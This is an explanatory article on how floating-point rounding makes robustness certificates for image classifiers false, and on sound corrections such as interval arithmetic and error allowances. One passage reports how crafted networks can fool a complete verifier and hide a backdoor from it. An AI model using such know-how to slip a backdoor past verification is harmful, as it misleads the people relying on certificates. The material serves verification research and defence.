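For a linear classifier with w = (1, 1) and b = −1, the point x = (1, 1) has a margin of 1. The weight vector has length √2, so the true radius is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds √2 from 1.4142 down to 1.41, divides 1 by 1.41 and returns 0.709. This certificate is false because the point (0.499, 0.499) is 0.7085 away from x, inside the certified radius, but has a score of −0.002 and therefore a different class.

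Rounding can also produce a safe error. With w = (2, 1), the length is √5, about 2.236, which rounds up to 2.24 and makes the radius slightly too small.

The error is much larger when big numbers nearly cancel. If w is again (1, 1), b is −100 and x is (94.3, 6.3), the true margin is 0.6. But the computer rounds 100.6 to 101 before subtracting 100, so it gets a margin of 1. It again certifies a radius of 0.709, although the true radius is 0.424.

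### Counterexamples inside the certified radius

Float32 keeps about seven significant digits and float64 about sixteen, so the gap between the true and the certified radius is usually tiny. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) introduces an attack that searches this gap. It moves an input by the certified radius straight towards the decision boundary, then tries up to thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in the last digits. Ordinary attacks such as PGD rarely find these points because their steps are too coarse.

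To test verifiers that return yes or no for a given radius, Jin and colleagues first found a counterexample by moving an image in steps of 0.00001 until the network's classification changed. They then ran the verifier with the distance moved as the radius. A sound verifier must not certify that radius, because there is a counterexample at that distance.

Computing the distance also involves rounding, so a point that seems to be inside the ball may be just outside. Jin and colleagues therefore used two criteria. The weaker one uses the distance computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The stronger one uses a guaranteed upper bound on the distance. Only the stronger criterion can prove that a certificate is false, and they applied it only to linear classifiers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The rows for random classifiers used random inputs, and all other rows used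 unaltered MNIST test images.

| Certification method and model | Weaker criterion | Stronger criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Exact formula, 45 linear classifiers, one per pair of digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, network with one hidden neuron | 2.6% | – |
| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 15.83% | – |
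| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden neurons, hidden-layer weights kept positive | 60.76% | – |
| Randomised smoothing, 100 hidden neurons | up to 21.11% | – |

The 50% result for random classifiers is consistent with rounding making a radius too large about as often as too small. Under the stronger criterion, the attack succeeded on 11 of the 45 digit classifiers, and the highest rate, 0.16%, was about three images. This is enough to refute soundness for the linear formula. The evidence for neural networks is weaker because, although the solver certified 1,531 of the 9,671 distances for the ordinarily trained network, some of those counterexamples may lie just outside the ball.

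Sampling probably explains more of the smoothing result than rounding does. At the same noise level, the attack's success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies to 4.79% with 10,000. The attack tried 1,000 neighbours per image, so there were many chances for a noisy vote to be wrong. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the failure probability that smoothing allows.

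The overestimates ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to about 1,000. At the small end, a digit classifier had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925 (with pixel values from 0 to 255) but a counterexample at 333.6087764918924. The overestimate of 1,000 came from a linear classifier constructed with extreme values, whose radius was above 10¹⁶, so the relative error was less than one part in 10¹².

Because of this range, subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius does not restore soundness. Jin and colleagues could still find counterexamples after subtracting 0.1. Reducing every radius by a fixed percentage would have been enough for their extreme classifier, but not for the example above in which 100.6 became 101.

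### How much rounding changes a VRA

Voráček and Hein argue that rounding matters little for Lipschitz networks. They estimate the error at about 10⁻⁸ per layer in float32, and such networks hardly amplify it because their Lipschitz constants are small.

For a VRA at a fixed radius, the objection is mostly right. The attack used a different radius for each image, right at the edge of what the certifier would accept. A VRA uses the same ε for every image, so the success rates in the table are not error rates for a VRA. Rounding in the certifier can change the result only for images whose largest certifiable radius is almost exactly ε.

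Such images are rare in the CIFAR-10 results for LiResNet. Its VRA falls by 13.5 percentage points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255, so about 1,350 of the 10,000 test images have thresholds in that range. If the thresholds are spread evenly, overstating the radius by one part in ten million at 36/255 would add about 0.0001 images to the count on average. The error would have to reach about 0.07% to add one image.

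Low precision can produce errors of that size. The 16-bit format float16 keeps 11 binary digits, so a single rounding can change a number by almost 0.05%, and computing a spectral norm involves many roundings. Anyone who computes norms in a 16-bit format should expect the VRA to shift and recompute them in float64 before publishing.

Rounding also matters more when an attacker chooses the input, because they can look for one right at the threshold, where the smallest error makes the certificate false. VRA on a fixed test set does not measure how the certifier handles such inputs, so the certifier can be unsound even if rounding has a negligible effect on the VRA.

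### Networks designed to exploit rounding

The estimate for LiResNet also assumes that nobody chose the weights to exploit rounding, for example by making them so small that the computed Lipschitz constant becomes 0. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that verifiers that rely on a numerical solver are vulnerable as well.

In theory, a complete verifier of this kind gives the exact answer for every input. Its solver uses floating-point arithmetic, though, and solvers commonly accept constraint violations below a small tolerance. For most networks this rarely affects the answer. But someone who designs the weights can make the answer depend on differences that the solver loses.

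Zombori and colleagues built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a leading complete verifier computed. They also showed that an attacker can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers, into any network without the verifier detecting it. The VRA that such a verifier computes for a network from an untrusted source can therefore be badly wrong, even though it gives good figures for ordinary networks.

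They found that adding a very small perturbation to the weights stops their attack. The perturbed network must then be the one verified and deployed. They suspect other numerical attacks exist, so this defence does not make the verifier sound. Voráček and Hein note that developers can adapt verifiers to account for rounding, and often do.

### Rounding every step in the safe direction

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. As *Learn and Verify* (2026) explains, the IEEE 754 floating-point standard lets a program choose to round up or down. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. Several libraries, including MPFI and C-XSC, provide this arithmetic.

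In the three-digit example, √2 becomes the interval from 1.41 to 1.42. Dividing 1 by this interval gives a radius between 0.704 and 0.710. The certifier returns the lower end, 0.704, which is below the true radius of 0.7071. Jin and colleagues prove that this method works for any certification formula if every operation in it has a sound interval version. When they used it to compute the radii of their random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to 0% under both criteria. They did not test it on the neural network verifiers.

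With outward rounding, the program has to compute two bounds for every number, and the intervals widen with each operation because the method assumes the worst rounding every time. PyRAT, one of the verifiers in the yearly competition, offers this option. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) report in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that this sound mode runs only on CPUs, not GPUs, and that users can switch it off for speed. Anyone reporting a VRA from PyRAT should therefore state which mode produced it.

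A certifier can save time by using outward rounding only where a mistake would be unsafe. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which concerns the stability of control systems, uses a verifier that can reject a candidate using ordinary floating-point arithmetic but accepts one only if the outward-rounded bounds pass. It treats overflow as a failure. For a VRA, the certifier could run the fast check on every image and the outward-rounded check only on those that pass. Wrongly rejecting an image lowers the VRA slightly but never produces a false certificate.

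### Calculating with exact fractions

Tobler and colleagues avoid most rounding by storing every number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length, which makes addition, subtraction, multiplication and division exact.

Square roots need another method because some, such as √2, cannot be written as fractions. Tobler and colleagues use Heron's method, which starts from a number r that is at least √x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of r and x/r. For x = 2, starting from r = 2, this gives 3/2, 17/12 and then 577/408, which is about 1.4142157. The average is never below √x, so the program can stop at any point and still have an upper bound. It stops once a step changes r by no more than 10⁻¹¹.

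The number of digits in these fractions roughly doubles at each step, which makes exact arithmetic slow. The same happens to every matrix entry in Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. Tobler and colleagues therefore cut the entries to 16 decimal places after each round and add a bound on the discarded part to the result. On a laptop, bounding the norms still took 17 minutes for their MNIST network and 19 hours for their CIFAR-10 network.

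Most of the difference comes from the size of the images. The work in Gram iteration grows with the cube of the matrix width, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3.9 times as many values as an MNIST image, so it needs about 60 times the work. An ImageNet image with 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same calculation on a dense first layer would take over 100,000 times as long as it does for CIFAR-10.

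Once the norms are known, certifying an image takes about 8 milliseconds, even with exact fractions, because the final check needs only a few operations per class.

### Gram iteration in float64

Murray uses exact fractions for the short calculations and float64 for the computationally intensive matrix products, bounding the rounding error of each product. The algorithm starts with A equal to the weight matrix M, which has float32 entries that float64 can hold exactly. The algorithm then loops through five steps, with twelve iterations in Murray's main experiments.

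1. Compute N, the float64 version of AᵀA, and refuse to certify if any entry has overflowed.
2. Compute ξ, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the rounding error in N. If A has p rows, each entry of N is a sum of p products, and ξ is about p × 2⁻⁵³ × ‖A‖F², where ‖A‖F is the Frobenius norm of A. A further tiny term covers products close to zero.
3. Compute c, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of N, and divide N by c using exact fractions. This keeps the entries from growing.
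4. Round the result to float64, which gives the new A, and compute t, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the change.
5. Store c and the total error for this round, δ = t + ξ/c.

After the last round, the program computes s, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the final A. It then goes through the stored values from last to first, each time replacing s with √(c × (s + δ)), rounded up. The final s is an upper bound on the spectral norm of M.

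The backward pass is valid because of an inequality that holds in every round:

‖old A‖² ≤ c × (‖new A‖ + δ).

The left side is the spectral norm of the exact product AᵀA. The program has divided this product by c and changed it by at most δ, so multiplying back and allowing for δ gives an upper bound. A slightly too large c does no harm, because the program divides and multiplies by the same c.

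One round on M = diag(2, 1), using three digits instead of float64, illustrates the calculation. The product N is diag(4, 1), with no rounding error, so this example leaves out ξ. Its Frobenius norm is 4.123, which gives c = 4.13. Dividing N by c and rounding gives diag(0.969, 0.242), with a rounding error of at most t = 0.0005. The Frobenius norm of this new matrix is at most s = 0.999. The backward step computes √(c(s + t)) = √(4.13 × 0.9995) and rounds it up to 2.04. The true spectral norm of M is 2, and one round in exact arithmetic would have given 2.031.

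Float64 is precise enough to make these allowances negligible. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 512 × 3,072 weights, so its Frobenius norm is the square root of a sum of almost 1.6 million squares. The worst-case rounding error in that sum is about 9% in float32 but less than two parts in ten billion in float64. Each square root in the backward pass also halves the relative error, so errors from the later rounds hardly matter.

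Murray's program bounded the norms of the CIFAR-10 network in 19.5 seconds, compared with 19 hours using exact fractions. On the MNIST network it took 5.5 seconds instead of 17 minutes. For the three image networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, each layer's bound agreed with the exact method's to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Before any allowance for rounding in the network, the two methods gave the same VRA to two decimal places for each network.

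Part of the gain comes from a shortcut that doesn't depend on float64. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so the program can start from MMᵀ instead of MᵀM when MMᵀ is smaller. For the first CIFAR-10 layer, this replaced a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with a 512 × 512 one and reduced the time from minutes to seconds. The two programs also ran on different laptops, so the ratio of about 3,500 between their times does not measure the effect of float64 alone.

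The Frobenius norm of each weight matrix is also a sound bound and takes less computation because it needs no iteration, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. On Murray's networks it was 4 to 16 times too high for each hidden layer. Multiplying the bounds over all layers made L 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large, so no image would have received a certificate.

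## Accounting for rounding in the network that is certified

Exact fractions and outward rounding make the certifier's calculation sound, but the resulting proof is about a network that computes in real arithmetic. The network that actually runs rounds its results, which can change the class it assigns to an input close to the decision boundary and make the certificate false even though the certifier worked correctly.

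### Images at the edge of what a verifier accepts

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such inputs. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify translates a network into linear constraints, using integer variables to record whether each ReLU is active, and passes them to the solver Gurobi. The networks' provable robustness was 94.63% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and 44.73% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

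The search starts from a test image that MIPVerify certifies and darkens it by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. It looks for a factor at which MIPVerify still certifies the image but would not if the factor were 10⁻⁷ smaller. The search uses MIPVerify to help find the point in the darkened image's ball with the smallest margin, which is almost zero. It then makes random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this point and keeps those that lower the margin in the network as it actually runs. After 1,000 rounds, it checks whether the class has changed.

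Jia and Rinard ran the search on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, had counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases. The other four methods had between 8 and 18 each.

These success rates are weak evidence about a VRA, because every refuted image was a copy of a test image, darkened to the edge of what the verifier accepts. The search also doesn't separate rounding in the network from the errors of Gurobi, which calculates in float64. In 18 of the 82 successes, the network already misclassified the weakest point before any random change.

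Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than the one reported, such as 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, does not guarantee the claim, because the size of the error depends on the network. They found, however, that a conservative verifier is harder to exploit. CROWN, which propagates bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

Jia and Rinard then built a network that CROWN would certify incorrectly. Its two scores are the output of a neuron u and a fixed value of 10⁻⁷. They set the constant term of u as high as they could while keeping u at zero throughout the ball in real arithmetic, so the second class should always have the higher score. CROWN certified the input, but in all five implementations, rounding raised u above 10⁻⁷ for some inputs in the ball and changed the class.

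### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

Lipschitz certifiers are also conservative, because they calculate L from the worst direction in every layer. Murray tested whether this is enough to compensate for the network's rounding errors, using the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. That certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own rounding could not explain a false certificate.

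Murray first searched for any counterexample. The search moved from a test image to a point across the decision boundary, then repeatedly halved the interval between them until it had one input on each side of the boundary, both almost touching it. Murray then searched for a point that the certifier certified at a radius reaching the other side. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each of the three networks (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) and confirmed each pair in exact arithmetic.

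In float32, these false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Even the largest is about 70,000 times smaller than 0.141, the smallest radius at which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated these networks. In float64, the radii were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. In float16, they reached 0.009, which is more than two of the 255 brightness steps of a single pixel.

The second search was for counterexamples at the standard radius around certified test images, which are the ones that matter for a VRA. It ran a PGD attack from every certified test image and rounded each candidate to whole brightness steps, so that the candidate, like the test image, was an ordinary image. It found no counterexample for any of the three networks.

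This result is expected given the size of the rounding errors. They can make a certificate false only if the errors in the margins at x and x′ together exceed the amount by which x passed the check plus the amount by which L × ε overstates the real fall in the margin between x and x′. In networks trained in the usual way, the errors are tiny, and this total is much larger for most certified test images.

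Murray then made the rounding errors larger without changing the reserves. The altered MNIST network adds 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLUs are active. The Lipschitz constant L also stays the same, because it doesn't depend on constant terms. But the rounding errors in the scores grow by about six orders of magnitude.

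| Altered network | Constant added | Certified test images refuted | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are false certificates for unaltered test images at standard radii. The counts are minimums because the attack can miss counterexamples. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33% on MNIST, and by less than two percentage points on the other two datasets, so measuring it does little to reveal the problem.

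### Why a large constant damages small scores

The spacing of float32 numbers explains the effect. A number near one million uses 20 of float32's 24 binary digits for its whole part. Four digits are left for the fraction, so neighbouring numbers are 1/16, or 0.0625, apart.

Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons with values 0.21, 0.21 and 0.41. The score for the first class is the sum of the first two values, 0.42, and the score for the second class is the third value, 0.41, so the network predicts the first class by a margin of 0.01.

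Adding 1,000,000 to each neuron and rounding to float32 gives 1,000,000.1875 for the first two and 1,000,000.4375 for the third. The output layer adds the first two and subtracts 2,000,000, so the first class scores 0.375. It subtracts 1,000,000 from the third, so the second class scores 0.4375 and wins by 0.0625. A certifier that uses real arithmetic would still give the first class a lead of 0.01.

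The same spacing is why a larger Lipschitz constant can't repair the certificate. In real arithmetic, a program that adds 1,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 1,000,000 returns the input unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, an input of 0.03125 gives a sum exactly halfway between two float32 numbers, which rounds down, and the program returns 0. The next larger float32 input, about 4 × 10⁻⁹ away, gives a sum that rounds up, and the program returns 0.0625. The output has changed almost 17 million times as much as the input.

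A Lipschitz constant bounds the change in a network's output by a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Rounding can violate this bound, because it can move the output by a whole rounding step however close the two inputs are. Since there are only finitely many float32 inputs, some constant does hold for the rounded network, but it would be far too large to certify anything useful. Rounding errors therefore need a separate allowance that doesn't depend on the distance between the inputs.

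### A check with an allowance for rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m(x) be the margin over one competing class in real arithmetic, and m̂(x) the margin between the rounded scores. Let e be an upper bound on the difference between the two at the input x, and E an upper bound on the difference at every point of the ball around x. For any x′ in the ball, three inequalities hold:

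1. m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E, because rounding changes the margin at x′ by at most E.
2. m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L × ε, because L is a Lipschitz constant for the real-arithmetic margin.
3. m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − e, because rounding changes the margin at x by at most e.

Together they give

m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − L × ε − e − E.

If the right-hand side is positive for every competing class, no float32 input in the ball can change the class, and the program issues the certificate. The proof must account for rounding twice because the Lipschitz step works only in real arithmetic. Rounding matters first in passing from the margin that the program computes at x to the real margin there, and again in passing from the real margin at x′ to the rounded one.

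The new check is at least as hard to pass as the old one, so accounting for rounding can lower the certified rate but not raise it. How much it lowers the rate depends on how tightly the program can bound e and E.

### How the error bound grows through the layers

For each layer, the program bounds the deviation D, which is the distance between the rounded signal and the real-arithmetic signal. D is zero at the input because the network and the proof start from the same float32 numbers.

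Each layer then stretches the deviation it receives by a factor close to the spectral norm of its weight matrix W. It also adds new rounding errors, which grow with the number of products in each sum and with the size of those products.

A single float32 operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a sum of n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. When n × u is small, this factor is close to n × u. The bound uses absolute values because rounding errors can remain even when the products cancel. The formula therefore uses W⁺, which is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The spectral norm of W⁺ can be much larger than that of W.

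Leaving out small terms for the layer's constants and for products close to zero, the bound for the next layer is

new D = (‖W‖ + κ‖W⁺‖) × D + κ‖W⁺‖ × r.

Here κ is about (n + 1) × u, and r is an upper limit on the length of the layer's input in real arithmetic. For the first layer, r is ‖x‖ + ε, and each layer multiplies it by at most ‖W‖. ReLU adds nothing to the deviation because it returns either its input or zero.

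The network from the first worked example has two hidden layers with spectral norms 2 and 1.25, a row difference of length 2, and a margin of 3. Suppose its input is a vector of 784 values with length 10, both hidden layers have 128 neurons, and removing the minus signs raises the three norms to 6, 4 and 3. The bounds over the ball of radius 0.3 are as follows.

| Stage | Products per sum | Norm | Norm without minus signs | Signal length, at most | Deviation, at most |
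|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | – | 10.3 | 0 |
| First hidden layer | 784 | 2 | 6 | 20.6 | 0.0029 |
| Second hidden layer | 128 | 1.25 | 4 | 25.75 | 0.0042 |
| Margin | 128 | 2 | 3 | – | 0.0091 |

So E is 0.0091. The same calculation with a starting length of 10 gives e = 0.0088. The check becomes 3 − 1.5 − 0.018 > 0, and the input passes easily. The largest radius that passes falls from 0.6 to about 0.596.

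The allowance can be much larger than the errors that actually occur, because it assumes that all errors point in the same direction, that every layer then amplifies them as much as possible, and that the signal grows as fast as possible.

Activation functions that round would add a further term, and Murray's theorem doesn't cover them. In real arithmetic, SoftSign, which computes x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that its float32 version returns 0.9375 for the input 15 and 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.0000029.

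### Ruling out overflow

These error bounds apply only while every result is a finite number. The largest finite float32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the largest finite float16 number is 65,504. A result beyond the limit becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number". No relative error bound holds for such results, so the program has to rule out overflow before using the formula above.

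The program has to rule out overflow for the whole ball, because the computation can overflow at a neighbour of x even when it doesn't at x. For each layer, the program computes upper limits on the largest single product and on the sum of the absolute values of the products, including the rounding error and the layer's constant. If both limits are below the largest finite number, the layer can't overflow anywhere in the ball.

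The overflow check for a layer depends on how large the layer's rounded inputs can be, which in turn depends on the deviation bound for the previous layer. The layer's own deviation bound is valid only if the layer passes the overflow check. The program therefore alternates between the check and the bound, one layer at a time. This isn't circular, because the deviation at the input is known to be zero.

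In Murray's float32 and float64 experiments, every network passed the overflow checks comfortably. The checks still matter for networks from untrusted sources, whose weights may be very large.

### Using a float64 run to tighten the bound

Before deployment, an engineer can run the network in any number format and measure the results. Murray replaces some of the worst-case assumptions with such measurements.

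At the input x, the program runs the network in both float32 and float64 and measures the distance between the two signals in the last hidden layer. It then adds the worst-case deviation of the float64 run, which is tiny. By the triangle inequality, the total is an upper bound on the float32 deviation at x, and using this bound makes e smaller.

The program can't measure the error at every point of the ball, but it can tighten its bounds on the signal lengths that E depends on. It adds together the length measured at x in the float64 run, the furthest that a change of size ε could move the signal, and the error of the float64 run. The sum is usually far below the worst-case length, because real signals rarely grow by the full spectral norm in every layer. Both tightened bounds are still upper bounds, so the certificates remain sound.

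### The cost in verified robust accuracy

Murray applied the check to six dense ReLU networks, all trained with GloRo to have small Lipschitz constants. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters and digits. Its ByClass split has 62 classes, and its Balanced split has 47 because it merges similar letters. The table shows VRA in per cent for networks that run in float32.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding in the network | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with float64 measurements |
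|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST ByClass, 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST Balanced, 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The worst-case allowance lowers VRA by 0.23 percentage points (23 images) on MNIST and by 19 points on CIFAR-10, where that is more than half of the VRA. Measuring only the error at x recovers 8.6 of those 19 points, and measuring the signal lengths as well recovers 10.6.

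Accounting for rounding lowers the certified rate by 27.2 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.16 on EMNIST ByClass. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so the size of those layers doesn't explain the difference. Murray attributes it to the length of the input relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the L × ε that the margin already has to cover grows with the radius. On average, an input is 207 times as long as its radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times as long on ByClass.

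The number of input values probably contributes too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an EMNIST image has 784, so the first layer's sums have almost four times as many terms on CIFAR-10, and their error bound is almost four times as large. If the first layers had the same norm, the new error in that layer, relative to the radius, would be about 23 times as large on CIFAR-10 by the formula above. Over all layers, Murray found that the average allowance was 1.09 times the average L × ε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on ByClass, a ratio of about 14.

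Width has a smaller effect. On HIGGS, Murray trained networks with 128 to 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. Over this range, the loss in certified rate rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points, but with the float64 measurements it never exceeded 1.4 points.

Most of the lost certificates may well be true. On CIFAR-10, attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the test images are not robust at this radius, but none of those images had a certificate even when rounding was ignored. The loss is the number of certificates that the bound can't prove once it accounts for rounding, and possibly none of them are false.

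The corrected check rejected every false certificate that the two searches had found. It certified no images at the standard radii on the altered networks with the large constants. This is safe, but many of those images may be robust. A user who sees that no images were certified can at least tell that something is wrong with the network.

In float64, every network kept the same certified images as without the allowance. In float16, the check certified no image on any network. The limit on the relative error of each operation is 8,192 times as high in float16 as in float32. In the worked example, the deviation bound after the first hidden layer would rise from 0.0029 to about 29, which exceeds the margin of 3. For CIFAR-10, n × u exceeds 1 in the first layer, so the program does not analyse the network.

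Float16 networks may still be robust despite this failure. The bound assumes that the network also adds in float16, whereas many accelerators multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32. Murray leaves such hardware to future work. For now, this method can't support a VRA for a network that runs in float16.

Certification still takes only 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, once the program has bounded the spectral norms with the float64 Gram iteration. Murray proved the theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, but there is no such proof that the Python program applies them correctly.

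### GPUPoly: intervals in every calculation

Verifiers that propagate bounds can account for the network's rounding as they go. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes GPUPoly, a verifier in the ERAN package that does this. GPUPoly bounds each neuron above and below by linear formulas in the neurons of earlier layers, and substitutes these formulas backwards until they depend only on the input.

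GPUPoly stores each coefficient in these formulas as an interval and rounds its ends outward, which accounts for the verifier's own rounding. To account for the network's rounding, it also widens each product in a sum to the next representable number before adding it. Müller and colleagues state that the result holds for every rounding mode and every order of addition. Using intervals doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

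GPUPoly still handles large networks. It can prove robustness for an image on a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,000 neurons, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, it certified 2,650 of the 10,000 test images, all correctly classified. CR-IBP, a faster method that ignores rounding, certified 1,654.

A user has to check which floating-point format a GPUPoly certificate covers. Murray explains that the certificate applies to a network running in the same format as the analysis, either float32 or float64. ERAN always passes GPUPoly its data in float64, so a VRA that ERAN produces with its normal settings covers a float64 run, even if the engineer deploys the network in float32.

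Murray compared GPUPoly with the Lipschitz check on the five image networks. The table shows VRA in per cent. For the third column, Murray modified GPUPoly to run its analysis in float64 and account for float32 rounding in the network's products.

| Network | GPUPoly, ignoring float32 rounding | GPUPoly, modified for float32 | GPUPoly, original float32 analysis | Lipschitz check with float64 measurements |
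|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 70.06 |

The Lipschitz check accounts for rounding by subtracting one allowance from the margin at the end, while GPUPoly widens the interval at every product and carries the widened intervals through all the later calculations. In the original float32 analysis, the verifier's own rounding adds to this widening and leaves almost nothing certified on four of the five networks.

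Murray's comparison favours GPUPoly in two ways. GPUPoly certifies an ℓ∞ box that fits inside the ℓ2 ball, which is a weaker guarantee. The modified version also omits some of the float32 rounding in the network's additions and input, so its figures are higher than a sound float32 verifier would give.

The choice of networks, however, favors Murray's check. All five were trained with GloRo, which rewards the small Lipschitz constants that the check needs. GPUPoly might do better on networks trained for bound propagation, like most of those in its own experiments. The table shows that accounting for float32 rounding can destroy a verifier's results, but it doesn't show which method is better for networks in general.

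### Mixed-integer programs, program code and quantised networks

A complete verifier needs a different correction because its analysis has no conservative margin to cover rounding errors. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FMIPVerify, which replaces the floating-point network with one that computes intervals of real numbers wide enough to contain the rounded results. FMIPVerify then translates this interval network into a mixed-integer program, as MIPVerify does with an ordinary network.

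A proof about the interval network also holds for the rounded network if the solver's own arithmetic is reliable. Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify improves significantly on MIPVerify. But according to Murray, they tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in Murray's experiments. FMIPVerify has not yet been shown to produce a VRA for full-size images.

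Tools that analyse a network's program code also account for its rounding, because they model every floating-point operation. They can handle activation functions that round too, provided they have a correct description of the mathematical library. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* found that eight such tools gave correct verdicts on an average of 11% of its test problems. The largest network in those problems has 170,000 parameters, while the smallest in Murray's experiments has 216,000.

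Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding errors instead of bounding them. If every signal is a multiple of one fixed step and every weight a multiple of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the rounding error stays below half of that product, the network can round each sum to the nearest multiple and recover the exact result, so the verifier and the network agree completely. This makes the network coarser, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

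### Can ordinary networks do without the correction?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring rounding when users trained the network themselves and run it in float32. Murray's attack found no false certificate for a test image on any of the three ordinary networks, and the false certificates that existed had radii of no practical interest. A real-arithmetic VRA for such a network is probably wrong by very few images, if any. An error in the training radius or the choice of test images would matter far more.

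However, this conclusion comes from measuring the network, and a real-arithmetic certificate doesn't include that measurement. The ordinary MNIST network and the one with the added constants have the same Lipschitz constants and almost the same margins, so the certifier gives them nearly the same results, even though only one of them has false certificates at the standard radius. Someone who downloads a network therefore can't tell from its real-arithmetic VRA whether it has false certificates at that radius.

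Numerical problems can also arise without an attacker. Jia and Rinard mention that MIPVerify had returned "not a number" for networks that other researchers had pruned (made smaller by removing some of the weights).

The attack's failure to find anything on the ordinary networks is also weaker evidence than a proof. For 843 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network's answer is correct and the real-arithmetic check certifies it, but the float32 check can't confirm it even with measurements. Nobody has found a counterexample for these images or shown that none exists.

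On five of the six networks, the sound float32 figure is within 1.2 points of the real-arithmetic one, so there is little reason not to report it. For the CIFAR-10 network, the figure to report is 27.52%, with 35.95% given separately as the real-arithmetic result. An engineer who needs the higher figure can run the same weights in float64, where the check with the allowance also certifies 35.95%. The network then runs more slowly and uses more memory, and the certificate covers only the float64 version.

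## Matching the certificate to the software and hardware that run the model

A certificate for a float64 network may not hold when the same weights run in float32. The number format is only one of the things that can change when a model moves from the machine that certified it to the one that runs it.

### One set of weights, several functions

A graphics processor runs each operation as a small program called a kernel. Software libraries contain many kernels for multiplying matrices, which split up the sums differently, and choose among them by the type of processor and the size of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that one device usually repeats a calculation exactly, but two generations of processor need not use the same kernel. According to *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU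 Matrix Multiplication* (2025), an input can also give slightly different outputs depending on whether it is processed alone or in a batch. A researcher who certifies images in batches of 256 and a product that classifies them one at a time may therefore run different functions, even on the same processor.

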